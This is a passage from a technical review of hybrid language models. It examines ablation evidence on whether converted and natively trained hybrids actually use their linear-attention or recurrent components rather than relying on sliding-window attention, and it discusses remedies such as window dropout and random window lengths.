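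A fair comparison also takes a lot of compute. Koutsiaris (2026), in *An Exploratory Ablation of a Small MLA–SSM Hybrid Language Model*, trained a parallel hybrid with a recurrent branch and a memory-saving form of attention, and versions without one or the other. After 4,000 training steps, perplexity was 240 for the full hybrid, 239 without attention and 315 without the recurrent branch. These results may not be enough to show that the recurrent branch accounts for nearly all of the hybrid's performance.

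Koutsiaris rightly presents the result as a hypothesis about this one implementation. Each version had a single training run, so the gap between 239 and 240 could be chance. The full hybrid also had about 217 million active parameters, while the version without recurrence had 177 million. Size alone probably doesn't explain the larger gap, since an ordinary Transformer with only 117 million reached 263. The evaluation texts may overlap with the training texts. Perplexity was the only measure of quality, and these comparisons used a context of 512 tokens, so a model that had lost the ability to retrieve a name from much earlier in a document could score just as well.

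## Why do Transformers converted into hybrids ignore their linear attention?

Bypass is most clearly documented in Transformers that developers convert with little extra training, replacing full attention with a short attention window and linear attention. Benfeghoul and colleagues switched off the linear attention in three of these models, and average accuracy on six benchmarks changed by no more than 1.5 points. This is probably because the window works well from the first step of training, which leaves little for the linear attention to learn.

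### How a conversion works

Conversion keeps most of the trained Transformer, including its feed-forward networks and the weights that produce queries, keys and values, but changes how the model compares queries with keys. *LoLCATs* (Zhang, Arora and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-step conversion method of the same name.

**Choosing a feature map.** In linear attention, a function $\phi$, called a feature map, has to imitate the exponential of softmax attention:

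$$\phi(q)^\top \phi(k) \approx \exp(q^\top k/\sqrt{d})$$

No feature map of finite size matches the exponential exactly, so LoLCATs learns an approximation. It takes the form of the map from Hedgehog, an earlier conversion method:

$$\phi(x) = [\,\mathrm{softmax}(Wx),\ \mathrm{softmax}(-Wx)\,]$$

The matrix $W$ is new and has to be trained. The first half of the map pushes negative entries towards zero, while the second half preserves the differences between them. In Llama 3 8B, $W$ turns 128 numbers into 64, and the two halves together give 128 features.

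Each attention layer's replacement is trained to imitate the original. As text runs through the model, each layer computes both its usual attention output $y$ and the replacement's output $\hat{y}$. The original weights stay frozen, and training adjusts the new ones to reduce the squared difference $\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2$. The layer passes $y$, not $\hat{y}$, to the next layer, so errors don't build up through the stack.

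**Brief fine-tuning.** The replacement now takes over, and the whole model trains on next-token prediction. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps this cheap by adding a small correction to each attention matrix:

$$W' = W + BA$$

With rank 8, $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this requires training about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The full procedure uses 40 million tokens and takes about 6.5 hours on one GPU for an 8-billion-parameter model.

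Converting Llama 3 8B to linear attention alone lowered its average score on six benchmarks from 72.0% to 55.3%. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept softmax attention for roughly the latest 64 tokens and used linear attention only for older ones, which raised the average to 70.7%. Without the imitation step, the version with this window still reached 68.8%. None of the versions compared used the window without linear attention, so the results could not show whether linear attention was still needed.

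*Liger* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) omits the imitation step. It uses gated linear attention and computes the forgetting factors from the existing keys, so the gating adds no new weights to train. It then fine-tunes the model with LoRA on 20 million tokens. The model also has a 64-token window.

### How the two outputs combine

Both methods compute the weighted sum $a \odot \text{SWA} + b \odot \text{LA}$ of the window's output and linear attention's. Liger fixes $a$ and $b$ at one half. In LoLCATs they depend on the text. Write $s_i$ for the score $q^\top k_i/\sqrt{d}$ and $c$ for the largest score in the window. The two parts then have total weights

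$$M_w = \gamma \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{window}} \exp(s_i - c), \qquad M_l = \phi(q)^\top \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{older}} \phi(k_j)$$

and their shares of the output are

$$a = \frac{M_w}{M_w + M_l}, \qquad b = \frac{M_l}{M_w + M_l}$$

Training can therefore increase the window's share by raising $\gamma$, a learned number, or by making the products for older tokens small.

### What happens when one part is off

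Benfeghoul and colleagues converted Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B themselves, following LoLCATs but fixing both weights at one half. For Llama3.1-8B, they used the LoLCATs team's published conversion. They then switched off parts of the converted models without further training. The table gives average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests (PIQA, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and MMLU). Random guessing would average about 33%.

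| Active parts | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original full attention | 68.26 | 71.32 | 73.01 |
| Window and linear attention | 65.48 | 67.55 | 71.08 |
| Window only | 65.56 | 66.08 | 71.45 |
| Linear attention only | 34.78 | 33.55 | 33.96 |
| No attention | 34.40 | 34.17 | 33.93 |

Mistral-7B scored slightly better without linear attention than with it. So did Llama3.1-8B on average, although its WinoGrande score rose by 4.0 points while its MMLU score fell by 3.3.

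Llama3-8B did not bypass its linear attention completely. Without it, the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a short passage, fell from 71.62% to 65.08%. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so a drop of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. The other five scores changed by 1.5 points or less.

The collapse with linear attention alone is weaker evidence of bypass. During conversion, linear attention handled only tokens outside the window. If it still covers only those tokens in the test, it has no input when the prompt fits inside the window. If it covers every token, it has to handle recent ones, which it was never trained on. Either way, a low score is unsurprising, even if linear attention had learned to handle tokens outside the window well.

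Liger's results are less one-sided than the averages suggest. Lan and colleagues report these figures for Llama-3-8B:

| Version of Liger | Perplexity | Average of six tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2.96 | 67.6 | 43.4 |
| Without gated linear attention | 3.01 | 66.2 | 37.0 |
| Without the window | 3.75 | 54.2 | 26.4 |

Benfeghoul and colleagues cite this as a similar imbalance. Most of the 1.4-point drop in the average comes from MMLU, which fell 6.4 points, while the average of the other five benchmarks fell only from 72.4 to 72.0. Without the window, gated linear attention also scored far above guessing. Other rows of the same comparison change how the model is trained, so each version was probably converted separately. If so, the scores measure how much the design gains from each part, not how much one finished model depends on that part.

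### Why the window absorbs the task

Benfeghoul and colleagues trace the problem mainly to the imitation step. They trained two feature maps for Mistral-7B, Hedgehog's original and the half-size one that LoLCATs uses, each towards three different targets. They then tested linear attention on its own, without fine-tuning.

| What the new attention had to match | Full-size map | Half-size map |
|---|---|---|
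| The original attention weights, using linear attention alone | 46.94 | 43.25 |
| The original output, using linear attention alone | 47.23 | 42.60 |
| The original output, using window and linear attention together | 35.41 | 34.59 |
| No attention, for comparison | 34.40 | 34.40 |

Matching the combined output left linear attention barely better than no attention. Halving the map lowered the score by another 4 to 5 points for the two targets that worked. The activation function (the softmax in Hedgehog's formula) also mattered. A plain exponential scored 46.11, while ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, scored 36.07. But LoLCATs already uses softmax, so its activation function can't explain the bypass.

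An example with invented numbers shows why linear attention learns so little from the combined target. Suppose the original attention gives 95% of its weight to the latest 64 tokens, whose values average 10, and 5% to older tokens, whose values average 2. Its output is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 9.6. The window outputs 10 without any training, so linear attention can remove a squared error of at most 0.16. If linear attention had to produce the whole output alone, starting from zero, the error would be 92.16, which is 576 times as large. Training on the combined output therefore gives linear attention a much weaker signal, and in LoLCATs training can also reduce the error by giving the window a larger share.

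This account fits the published LoLCATs model better than the two conversions with fixed weights, because there the window's share cannot grow. Fine-tuning may matter more in those. The window and linear attention use the same query, key and value weights, so LoRA can adapt these weights to suit the window. Scores for Mistral-7B on HellaSwag with only the window active support this:

| Fine-tuning before the test | HellaSwag, window only |
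|---|---|
| None | 51.19 |
| One epoch with linear attention alone | 48.63 |
| One epoch with window and linear attention | 65.92 |

An epoch here is one pass through about 25 million tokens. The window's performance on its own improved greatly only when the window was present during fine-tuning. Liger also supports this, since it relies heavily on its window but never uses an imitation target.

The comparison of targets has two weaknesses. The map that learned from the combined output was trained only on older tokens but tested on recent ones too, and this mismatch may explain some of the 12-point gap. The result is also much less clear for the Llama models. With linear attention alone, no target got Llama3-8B above 38.2% or Llama3.1-8B above 35.5%. Yet a linear attention that scored only 34.59% alone in Llama3-8B raised HellaSwag accuracy by 27 points when the window was added. A low score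 in isolation therefore doesn't show that linear attention is useless in combination.

### Three remedies

Benfeghoul and colleagues propose three ways to make linear attention learn before, or without, the window's help.

The remedy that needs the least training is to train linear attention alone to match the original attention weights, then add sliding-window attention only at inference. One epoch of this training is enough, without fine-tuning. Linear attention must then cover only tokens outside the window. When it covered all tokens, Llama3-8B's average score fell from 67.91% to 51.41%.

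HedgeCATs starts with the same imitation step and then fine-tunes with the window in place. The fine-tuning has to be short. In Llama3-8B, the gap between the complete model and the window alone shrank from 3.0 points after one epoch to 1.7 after five, as the complete model got worse and the window alone got better.

Scheduled sliding-window dropout instead switches the window off at random during fine-tuning, so the model often has to predict text using linear attention alone. In the most successful schedule, the window covered 32 tokens and was off 90% of the time in the first epoch, 75% in the second and 50% from the third onward. *Short window attention enables long-term memorization (2025)* similarly varies the window's length at random during training.

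The table shows the results after one epoch of fine-tuning for HedgeCATs and five for window dropout. A larger gap between "both" and "window" means the model depends more on linear attention.

| Conversion | Mistral-7B, both | Mistral-7B, window | Llama3-8B, both | Llama3-8B, window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoLCATs, reimplemented | 65.48 | 65.56 | 67.55 | 66.08 |
| Window added at inference | 66.02 | 61.66 | 67.91 | 61.83 |
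| HedgeCATs | 65.85 | 65.09 | 68.99 | 66.02 |
| Window dropout | 66.30 | 64.04 | 68.58 | 64.65 |

All three remedies increase dependence on linear attention, but by different amounts. HedgeCATs gives the best score for Llama3-8B but hardly changes Mistral-7B's dependence, since removing linear attention still lowers its score by less than a point. Window dropout increases dependence more, though the effect fades with training. In Mistral-7B, removing linear attention lowered the score by 3.8 points after one epoch and 2.3 after five. Adding the window at inference leads to the largest drops when linear attention is removed, and it requires the least compute.

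Benfeghoul and colleagues state that all three methods recover over 95% of the original model's performance. Their detailed results support this for the versions in the table, but some other versions they tested recovered less. Llama3.1-8B, which they tested only with the window added at inference, recovered between 93.4% and 94.2%. Mistral-7B recovered between 90.0% and 93.8% under a dropout schedule in which the window grew from 4 to 64 tokens.

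A 95% recovery rate is also weak evidence that a converted model uses its linear attention. Mistral-7B recovers 50% with no attention, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests, and the LoLCATs conversion that bypassed linear attention had already recovered 95.9%. Averages can also hide large losses on individual benchmarks. With the window added at inference, Llama3-8B fell from 63.85% to 49.22% on MMLU.

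The remedies also don't always give a better model. The published LoLCATs version of Llama3.1-8B averaged 71.08%, while Benfeghoul and colleagues' best version averaged 68.78%, although they say that LoLCATs hybrids consistently score below their own. This shows that a more balanced model can be less accurate, but not that bypass is beneficial, because the two versions also differ in training data and in how they mix the outputs.

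### Is linear attention only replacing a few missing tokens?

The remedies make models depend on linear attention, but possibly not for its memory. Transformers tend to give a large share of their attention to the first few tokens of a text, even when those tokens mean little. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks because they absorb attention not needed elsewhere. Once a sliding window moves past them, that attention has to go to other tokens, and performance can collapse.

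Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026), in *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, tested a simple fix. They took unconverted Transformers and let each token attend to the first 4 tokens and the latest 60, with no further training. On the same six benchmarks, this equalled or beat converted models in most comparisons:

| Model | Original | Window with sinks, no training | LoLCATs | Liger |
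|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 72.3 | 71.2 | 70.7 | 65.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.9 | 71.0 | 70.7 | 67.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.5 | 71.8 | 70.3 | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 79.1 | 78.2 | 75.6 | not tested |

These results suggest that the remedies may raise accuracy partly by restoring the stabilizing effect of the sinks. In Mistral-7B with its original weights, restricting attention to a window without sinks cut HellaSwag accuracy from 74.60% to 51.19%, and adding linear attention brought it back to 70.57%. But in the base version of the same model, a window with four sinks lost only 0.6 points compared with full attention. Most of the recovery with linear attention may therefore have come from this stabilizing effect rather than from information about the passage carried from older tokens.

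Benfeghoul and colleagues tested the first eight tokens without a window, and scores were close to guessing. They did not report results for a window with sinks. Removing linear attention while keeping the sinks would distinguish the two explanations. Without that test, the gaps in the remedies table show that the models need linear attention, but not that they need it as a memory.

### Do short prompts explain the bypass?

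Benchmark prompts that fit into the window could make linear attention appear unused. This is clearly a problem with WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a word in a short sentence refers to. When Benfeghoul and colleagues added the window at inference without fine-tuning, all three models scored exactly the same on WinoGrande as the unconverted originals, with or without linear attention. The prompts almost certainly fit into the 64-token window, in which case attention within the window is the same as full attention.

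Removing linear attention from the same models also had little effect on PIQA and the two ARC tests, changing their scores by less than 1.6 points. Four of the six benchmarks are thus nearly insensitive to linear attention, and the six-benchmark average dilutes any effect on HellaSwag and MMLU.

But short prompts can't explain the whole result, because HellaSwag does react to the loss of linear attention when a model depends on it:

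| Change in HellaSwag when linear attention is off | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window added at inference | −19.4 | −27.2 | −26.7 |
| LoLCATs conversion | −0.7 | −6.5 | +0.6 |

Both rows use the same questions, so the difference between them must come from how the models were converted, not from prompt length.

Longer prompts don't show linear attention contributing either, at least in the standard conversions. Liger's larger loss on MMLU seemed to give some support to the objection, since its version of the test puts five worked examples before each question. But Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues found that unconverted Llama-3-8B, with a 64-token window and sinks, scored 59.8% on five-example MMLU, higher than both the complete Liger model (43.4%) and LoLCATs (52.8%).

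A short window can do well on such prompts partly because information can travel further than the window's length. Each layer can carry it forward by up to one window, so 32 layers with a 64-token window can reach back about 2,000 tokens. Information doesn't always survive this process, though, and scores can fall on tasks that need exact details from further back. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems that the model solves by writing out its reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.8% with full attention, 2.7% with the 64-token window and sinks, and 0.6% after conversion with LoLCATs. The converted model's linear attention did not make up for what the short window missed, whereas widening the window to 512 tokens brought the unconverted model back to 49.2%.

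Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues also compared the three methods, all with 128-token windows, on needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which the model must find one item in a long text. In one version, all three scored 100% at about 500 tokens, but at about 1,000 tokens the unconverted model with sinks scored 33.0%, LoLCATs 17.4% and Liger 1.6%. These are comparisons between different models, not ablations, so linear attention might be active in the converted models and still give poor results. Either way, it isn't providing the long memory that developers added it for.

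### Linear attention can learn if the data require it

An experiment in the original LoLCATs paper shows that this failure isn't built into the architecture. Zhang and colleagues hid a random five-digit passkey in about 8,000 tokens of filler and asked converted versions of Llama 3 8B to repeat it. The version converted on Alpaca, a collection of mostly short instructions and answers, failed every time, while the version converted on 10,000 passkey examples succeeded every time, wherever the passkey was.

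A passkey near the beginning is more than 7,000 tokens from the question, too far for 32 layers of short windows to relay, so the information must have passed through linear attention. The model learned to retrieve it with the combined imitation target that Benfeghoul and colleagues identify as the main cause of bypass, so that target makes bypass likely but not inevitable. If the training text often requires distant tokens, the window can't match the original output by itself, and linear attention can learn to reduce the remaining error. However, the test prompts followed the same template as the training examples, so the result doesn't show that the model could retrieve other kinds of information.

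Ordinary conversion data put little pressure on the model to use its linear attention. Developers pack several short Alpaca examples into each training sequence, so a 1,024-token sequence may contain no useful connection over that distance. Zhang and colleagues measured how far back the original model's attention reached in different texts and found that it reached further in RedPajama, a general pretraining corpus. Converting on RedPajama raised MMLU accuracy from 52.8% to 55.2%, and selecting the texts with the longest reach raised it to 56.5%. Scores on the other five benchmarks fell. The MMLU gain is consistent with better use of linear attention, but without an ablation, it could also have come from the window attention.

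### What later conversions change

Several later methods alter the parts of the process that seem to encourage bypass. Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures*, keep four sink tokens and replace plain linear attention with mLSTM, a gated version. A learned gate $o_t$ between 0 and 1 sets the balance for each token and head:

$$\text{output}_t = o_t\,\text{mLSTM}_t + (1 - o_t)\,\text{SWA}_t$$

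They report that the mLSTM, the window and the sinks are all critical to good performance. But their imitation step still matches the combined output, and the gate can close the recurrent path completely, so the design itself doesn't prevent the model from bypassing it.

*STILL* (2026) uses a score computed from each token's content to choose which tokens receive softmax attention, instead of always taking the most recent ones, and sends the rest to linear attention. Softmax attention could still end up with nearly all the tokens that matter.

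Other conversions avoid the short window by keeping full attention in some layers and using linear attention in the rest. For example, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, choose the layers by measuring their importance. In *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026), the linear layers first learn to match the original model's internal vectors, and synthetic retrieval tasks then help determine which layers keep full attention. The linear layers in these models have no window that could compensate for unused linear attention, but the full-attention layers elsewhere might still do so. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* describes earlier conversions of this type as also performing poorly on long texts, even after training on more than 10 billion tokens.

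Removing softmax attention prevents this bypass, and with more training the results can be good. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues include QRWKV7, a conversion of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that uses only a recurrent mixer and was trained on 600 million tokens, 15 times as many as LoLCATs. QRWKV7 scored 29.6% on GSM8K. The original model scored 75.6% with full attention, 41.7% with a 512-token window, and 0% with a 64-token window and sinks. A converted recurrent component can therefore carry information that a short window loses, though QRWKV7 still did much worse than full attention or the 512-token window.

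## Does a long attention window stop the recurrent memory from learning?

In the conversions above, attention had a head start because its weights came from a finished Transformer. Neither component has that advantage in a native hybrid, but a long window still covers most of the earlier text the model needs for its predictions. In *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, Cabannes, Beck and colleagues at Meta found that a hybrid with a 2,048-token window was much worse at retrieving distant information than the same hybrid with a 128-token window, probably because training put less pressure on its recurrent layers to learn the task.

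### The SWAX experiment

The hybrid, SWAX, alternates sliding-window attention with mLSTM layers, the gated linear attention used in xLSTM. It has no full attention, so only the mLSTM layers have direct access to anything older than the window. The main models have 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers, 12 of each. Cabannes and colleagues trained each one on 150 billion tokens, mostly web text and code, in sequences of about 16,000 tokens. Only the window length differed between the hybrids.

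| Model | Window | Perplexity on code | Average of 12 short tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLSTM | none | 2.602 | 38.93 |
| SWAX | 128 | 2.551 | 39.81 |
| SWAX | 256 | 2.540 | 40.56 |
| SWAX | 512 | 2.546 | 40.69 |
| SWAX | 1,024 | 2.538 | 40.51 |
| SWAX | 2,048 | 2.523 | 40.88 |
| Transformer | full attention | 2.431 | 41.57 |

The hybrid with the longest window does best on both measures. De and colleagues had earlier compared windows by perplexity alone and also favoured long ones.

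The ranking reversed on needle-in-a-haystack tests. Averaged over all tasks and text lengths, the model with the 128-token window scored 16 points higher than the one with the 2,048-token window. Cabannes and colleagues report this as a relative gain of 88.9%, which implies averages of about 34% and 18%. At 131,000 tokens, eight times the training length, models with shorter windows still found a single needle about 30% of the time, while the model with the longest window scored near zero.

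### Why a longer window would weaken the recurrent layers

Cabannes and colleagues attribute the difference to how much training signal the recurrent layers receive. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 tokens in the training text each depend on one earlier item, which is within 128 tokens in 900 cases, between 128 and 2,048 tokens back in 80, and further back in 20. With a 128-token window, the model needs its recurrent layers for 100 predictions. With a 2,048-token window, it needs them for only 20, because softmax attention can handle the other 80 more precisely. The recurrent layers then get a fifth as many training examples that require them to carry information from beyond the window.

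This explanation assumes that training at medium distances also helps at long ones. That is plausible because a recurrent layer applies the same update rule at every token. The 30% score far beyond the training length is also consistent with the assumption.

Stacking the windows probably adds to the competition between attention and the recurrent layers. Twelve layers with 2,048-token windows can in principle reach back 24,576 tokens, more than a training sequence, because each layer passes information to the next. With 128-token windows, the limit is 1,536. The long-window model could therefore, in theory, learn every dependency in its training data without using its recurrent layers. At 131,000 tokens, the windows can no longer cover the distance, and the recurrent layers have had little training in doing so.

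### Did the window take over recall?

If the recurrent layers in the long-window hybrid add nothing to recall, a model without them should score about the same. Cabannes and colleagues report in an appendix that they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with no recurrence and a 2,048-token window in every layer. Its needle accuracy was very similar to that of the hybrid with the same window. But with 128-token windows, the hybrid and the attention-only model behaved quite differently.

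The match is only suggestive, because two models can reach the same score in different ways. The attention-only model has 24 attention layers and the hybrid has 12. Those 12 may be enough on their own, or the hybrid's recurrent layers may make up for the missing ones. Resetting the recurrent state in the trained hybrid would help show which is true, but Cabannes and colleagues do not report such an ablation.

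The comparison also tests only long-range recall. The recurrent layers of the long-window hybrid may still improve ordinary prediction, but the study does not report perplexity for the attention-only model with the 2,048-token window, which could show whether they do. The evidence therefore suggests that the hybrid underuses its recurrent layers for long-range recall, not that it bypasses them completely.

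### Training with random window lengths

To get the benefits of both windows, Cabannes and colleagues varied the length during training. For each batch, they used a 128-token window with probability $p$ and a 2,048-token window otherwise. They set $p$ to 0.5 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 0.75 for a 7-billion-parameter one. They kept the window at 2,048 tokens for the last 10% of training, which they call annealing, and used the same length for testing. Scheduled sliding-window dropout in converted models works on the same principle but switches the window off entirely.

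At 1.4 billion parameters, random windows gave a perplexity of 2.502, better than any fixed window. Compared with a fixed 2,048-token window, the short-task average was almost the same, at 40.81, and the needle average was nearly twice as high, at 34.55%. This is the best evidence that the poor recall comes from training rather than from the long window itself, because both models have the same architecture and use the same window when tested.

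The results at 7 billion parameters are less clear-cut:

| Window in training | Needle average | Average of 12 short tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (pure xLSTM) | 37.19 | 48.15 |
| 128 | 34.76 | 48.80 |
| 2,048 | 29.52 | 49.32 |
| Random, $p$ = 0.5 | 30.78 | 48.85 |
| Random, $p$ = 0.75 | 37.73 | 48.95 |
| Random, $p$ = 0.9 | 34.55 | 49.08 |
| Random, $p$ = 0.75, annealed | 37.87 | 49.52 |

The short window's advantage in recall shrinks from 16 points to 5. On needle tests with many similar distractors, the long window is slightly better (12.29% against 9.96%). Pure xLSTM also beats both fixed-window hybrids. The hybrids have half as many recurrent layers as pure xLSTM, so their weaker results could reflect reduced memory capacity as well as competition from attention.

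How well the remedy works depends on $p$. A value of 0.5 worked well in the smaller model but gained only 1.3 points over the fixed long window in the larger one. If Cabannes and colleagues chose 0.75 using these same scores, its lead is probably somewhat inflated. Annealing improved both averages at 7 billion parameters, but at 1.4 billion it lowered the needle average from 36.61% to 34.55% and raised the short-task average by only 0.2 points.

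### Do the gains extend beyond needle tests?

Cabannes and colleagues also tested 1.4-billion-parameter models on LongBench, which includes question answering, summarization and code completion over long inputs, and on BABILong, which requires reasoning about facts scattered through a long text. They repeated part of the experiment with Gated DeltaNet in place of the mLSTM layers.

| Recurrent layer | Test | Window 128 | Window 2,048 | Random |
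|---|---|---|---|---|
| mLSTM | LongBench | 10.67 | 11.14 | 11.79 |
| mLSTM | LongBench v2 | 22.99 | 22.65 | 27.26 |
| mLSTM | BABILong | 4.68 | 7.29 | 9.35 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Needles, several queries | 40.58 | 28.80 | 40.90 |
| Gated DeltaNet | LongBench | 9.14 | 11.42 | 9.94 |
| Gated DeltaNet | BABILong | 3.74 | 8.95 | 7.21 |

The needle result also holds for Gated DeltaNet. This test used texts of 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, so a long window can hurt recall even at lengths the model saw in training.

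On the original LongBench and BABILong, the fixed 2,048-token window beats the fixed 128-token one with either recurrent layer. Random windows do best with mLSTM, but the fixed long window does best with Gated DeltaNet. All these scores are low, and LongBench v2 offers four answers per question, so guessing would give 25%. The models may be too weak for these tests to show how well their memory works. Still, the claim that short windows improve long-context performance has good support only for needle-style recall.

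### Overlapping memories and stuck gates

The window and the recurrent memory could also compete less if they stored different tokens. *Native Hybrid Attention for Efficient Sequence Modeling* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that passes a token to the recurrent memory only when the token leaves the window. A single softmax then covers the tokens in the window and the compressed slots of the memory. With 340 million parameters, the model averaged 38.60% accuracy on six recall tests. Accuracy fell to 35.76% when the window and the memory overlapped, and to 29.58% without the recurrent memory.

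A longer window sometimes helped in this design. With 64 memory slots, recall rose from 31.90% with an 8-token window to 38.60% with 32 tokens, then fell to 37.83% with 64. This drop is small, and Du and colleagues report single runs. But the earlier rise suggests that a window can be too short as well as too long, perhaps because the compressed memory then has to handle nearby details that it stores poorly.

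A recurrent memory can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the window. Infini-attention, which Munkhdalai, Faruqui and Gopal (2024), in *Leave No Context Behind*, introduced, splits a text into segments. Softmax attention works within the current segment, while a linear-attention memory holds a compressed record of earlier ones. A learned number $\beta$ sets the balance in each head:

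$$\text{output} = \sigma(\beta)\,\text{memory} + (1-\sigma(\beta))\,\text{local attention}$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Hugging Face's *A failed experiment* (2024) describes an attempt to add this memory to Llama 3 8B. The model could not retrieve a needle from an earlier segment, and about 95% of the gates $\sigma(\beta)$ stayed near 0.5. The team estimated that, at their learning rate, $\beta$ could move by only about 0.03 over the whole run, which would keep every gate between 0.49 and 0.51 regardless of the data.

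They then trained a 200-million-parameter model with a much higher learning rate for the gates. This model produced nonsense when they removed the memory, yet it still missed every needle placed in the first of two segments. It depended on its memory but could not retrieve exact details from it. After they stopped applying weight decay (a pull towards zero) to $\beta$ and trained with 16 segments of 64 tokens, the gate values spread over the full range and the model retrieved a needle in at least one case.

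More segments should make the memory more useful to the model, but the team changed the weight decay at the same time, so we can't tell which change helped. Hugging Face found the final model too unreliable to pursue and reports that performance fell as the number of compressions grew. The experiment therefore doesn't support blaming the long window, though it does show that poor recall can come from badly tuned gates or from compression itself.

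### The same competition with full attention

Cabannes and colleagues also replaced the recurrent layers of SWAX with full attention. Longer training windows again reduced needle accuracy, on texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. A long window therefore seems to weaken the training of whichever layers have to handle distant information, whether or not they are recurrent.

Xiaomi found a similar effect in a much larger model. Its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, each trained on 250 billion tokens and then on another 40 billion in longer sequences. On general benchmarks, windows of 128 and 512 tokens gave similar results, but several long-context tests separated them:

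| Attention | NoLiMa | RULER, 32,000 tokens | MRCR | GSM-Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full in every layer | 49.7 | 89.4 | 32.5 | 12.3 |
| 128-token window and full | 51.2 | 89.4 | 34.4 | 17.3 |
| 512-token window and full | 38.5 | 84.7 | 19.6 | 17.2 |

Xiaomi's team hypothesises that a short window creates a clearer division of labour, in which the full-attention layers learn to handle long distances. Models with the two windows score almost the same on GSM-Infinite, a test of long-context reasoning.

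Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) call the effect "Large-Window Laziness" in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*. They tracked retrieval heads, the attention heads that find and copy distant items, and found that these formed later when the other layers had larger windows. But the disadvantage shrank as training increased from 100 to 1,000 tokens per parameter, and hybrids with different windows approached the same long-context performance.

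The smaller SWAX models received about 107 tokens per parameter, near the bottom of that range. More training might therefore narrow their gap too, but it might not close it. The hybrids that Qiao and colleagues trained could converge because they all had full attention, whereas SWAX depends on a recurrent state of limited size.

The best window may also change during training. Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, trained hybrids of sliding-window and full attention on 4,000-token sequences and found that shorter windows worked better on longer texts. When they continued training on 32,000-token sequences, widening the window from 128 to 2,048 tokens gave the best results in models of 376 and 776 million parameters.

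When the window stayed at 128 in the second stage, the query and key weights of the window layers changed much more than those of the full-attention layers. Loss fell sharply at early positions in the text but only slightly at late ones. Most of the additional learning took place in the short-window layers. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by widening the window and by using a training objective that puts more weight on tokens that depend on distant context. Their results suggest starting with a short window and widening it later. The annealing in SWAX follows a similar order, ending with only the long window.

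Full attention works like a window that covers the whole text. If long windows keep recurrent layers from learning long-range memory, recurrent layers paired with full attention should learn even less of it. Qiao and colleagues tested trained hybrids that paired full attention with Lightning Attention (a linear attention with fixed forgetting factors), Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet. They limited one component at a time to about the latest 2,048 tokens and measured perplexity on tokens that depend on distant context. Perplexity got much worse when they limited full attention but barely changed when they limited the recurrent layers. These models had only about 100 million non-embedding parameters, and the test would not detect any contribution from the recurrent layers over shorter distances.

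## Do hybrids trained from scratch depend on both components?

Removing a recurrent layer tests everything it does, whereas limiting how far back it can reach tests only its long-range memory. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Functional Component Ablation Reveals Specialization Patterns in Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, removed the recurrent and attention components in turn from two small hybrids trained from scratch. Removing either one reduced most benchmark scores to roughly the level of guessing, so these models don't bypass their recurrent component as some converted Transformers do.

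Borobia and colleagues also call recurrence the "backbone" of both models. That claim is less well supported, because the recurrent part of each model is larger than the attention part. In Qwen, the recurrent part also includes the first layer, which all kinds of language models depend on heavily.

### Benchmark scores without one component

The two models are Qwen3.5-0.8B, a sequential hybrid, and Falcon-H1-0.5B, a parallel one. Borobia and colleagues chose small models so they could test every layer on a single GPU. The table gives accuracy in per cent. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods.

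| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, intact | 48.9 | 35.0 | 74.2 | 51.6 | 28.5 |
| Qwen without linear attention | 25.0 | 0.0 | 26.1 | 26.8 | 23.0 |
| Qwen without softmax attention | 21.4 | 0.0 | 22.7 | 34.1 | 26.7 |
| Falcon, intact | 56.8 | 40.0 | 73.6 | 51.2 | 22.3 |
| Falcon without Mamba-2 | 22.4 | 3.0 | 21.1 | 26.5 | 26.3 |
| Falcon without attention | 22.8 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 36.9 | 22.7 |

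The Falcon result is stronger evidence against bypass than the Qwen result. Zeroing one of Falcon's branches leaves the feed-forward networks in place, so the collapse must come from losing the branch. The Qwen ablation also removed the feed-forward networks, so scores could have collapsed even if the model did not use the mixers. However, zeroing only the mixers of the first three layers in the larger Qwen3.5-9B destroyed retrieval, so models in this family probably do use their recurrent component.

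HellaSwag is the only benchmark that clearly separates the two ablations. Both models score well above the 25% expected from guessing without attention, but barely above it without recurrence. The test used 2,000 questions, so the gaps of 7 and 10 points are too large to be chance. Falcon's small gain on TruthfulQA without Mamba-2 is harder to interpret. Borobia and colleagues suggest that the damaged model may be less confident in misleading answers, but the intact model already scores so low that the change could be noise.

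### Is recurrence the backbone?

The backbone claim rests mainly on perplexity, measured on Wikipedia text:

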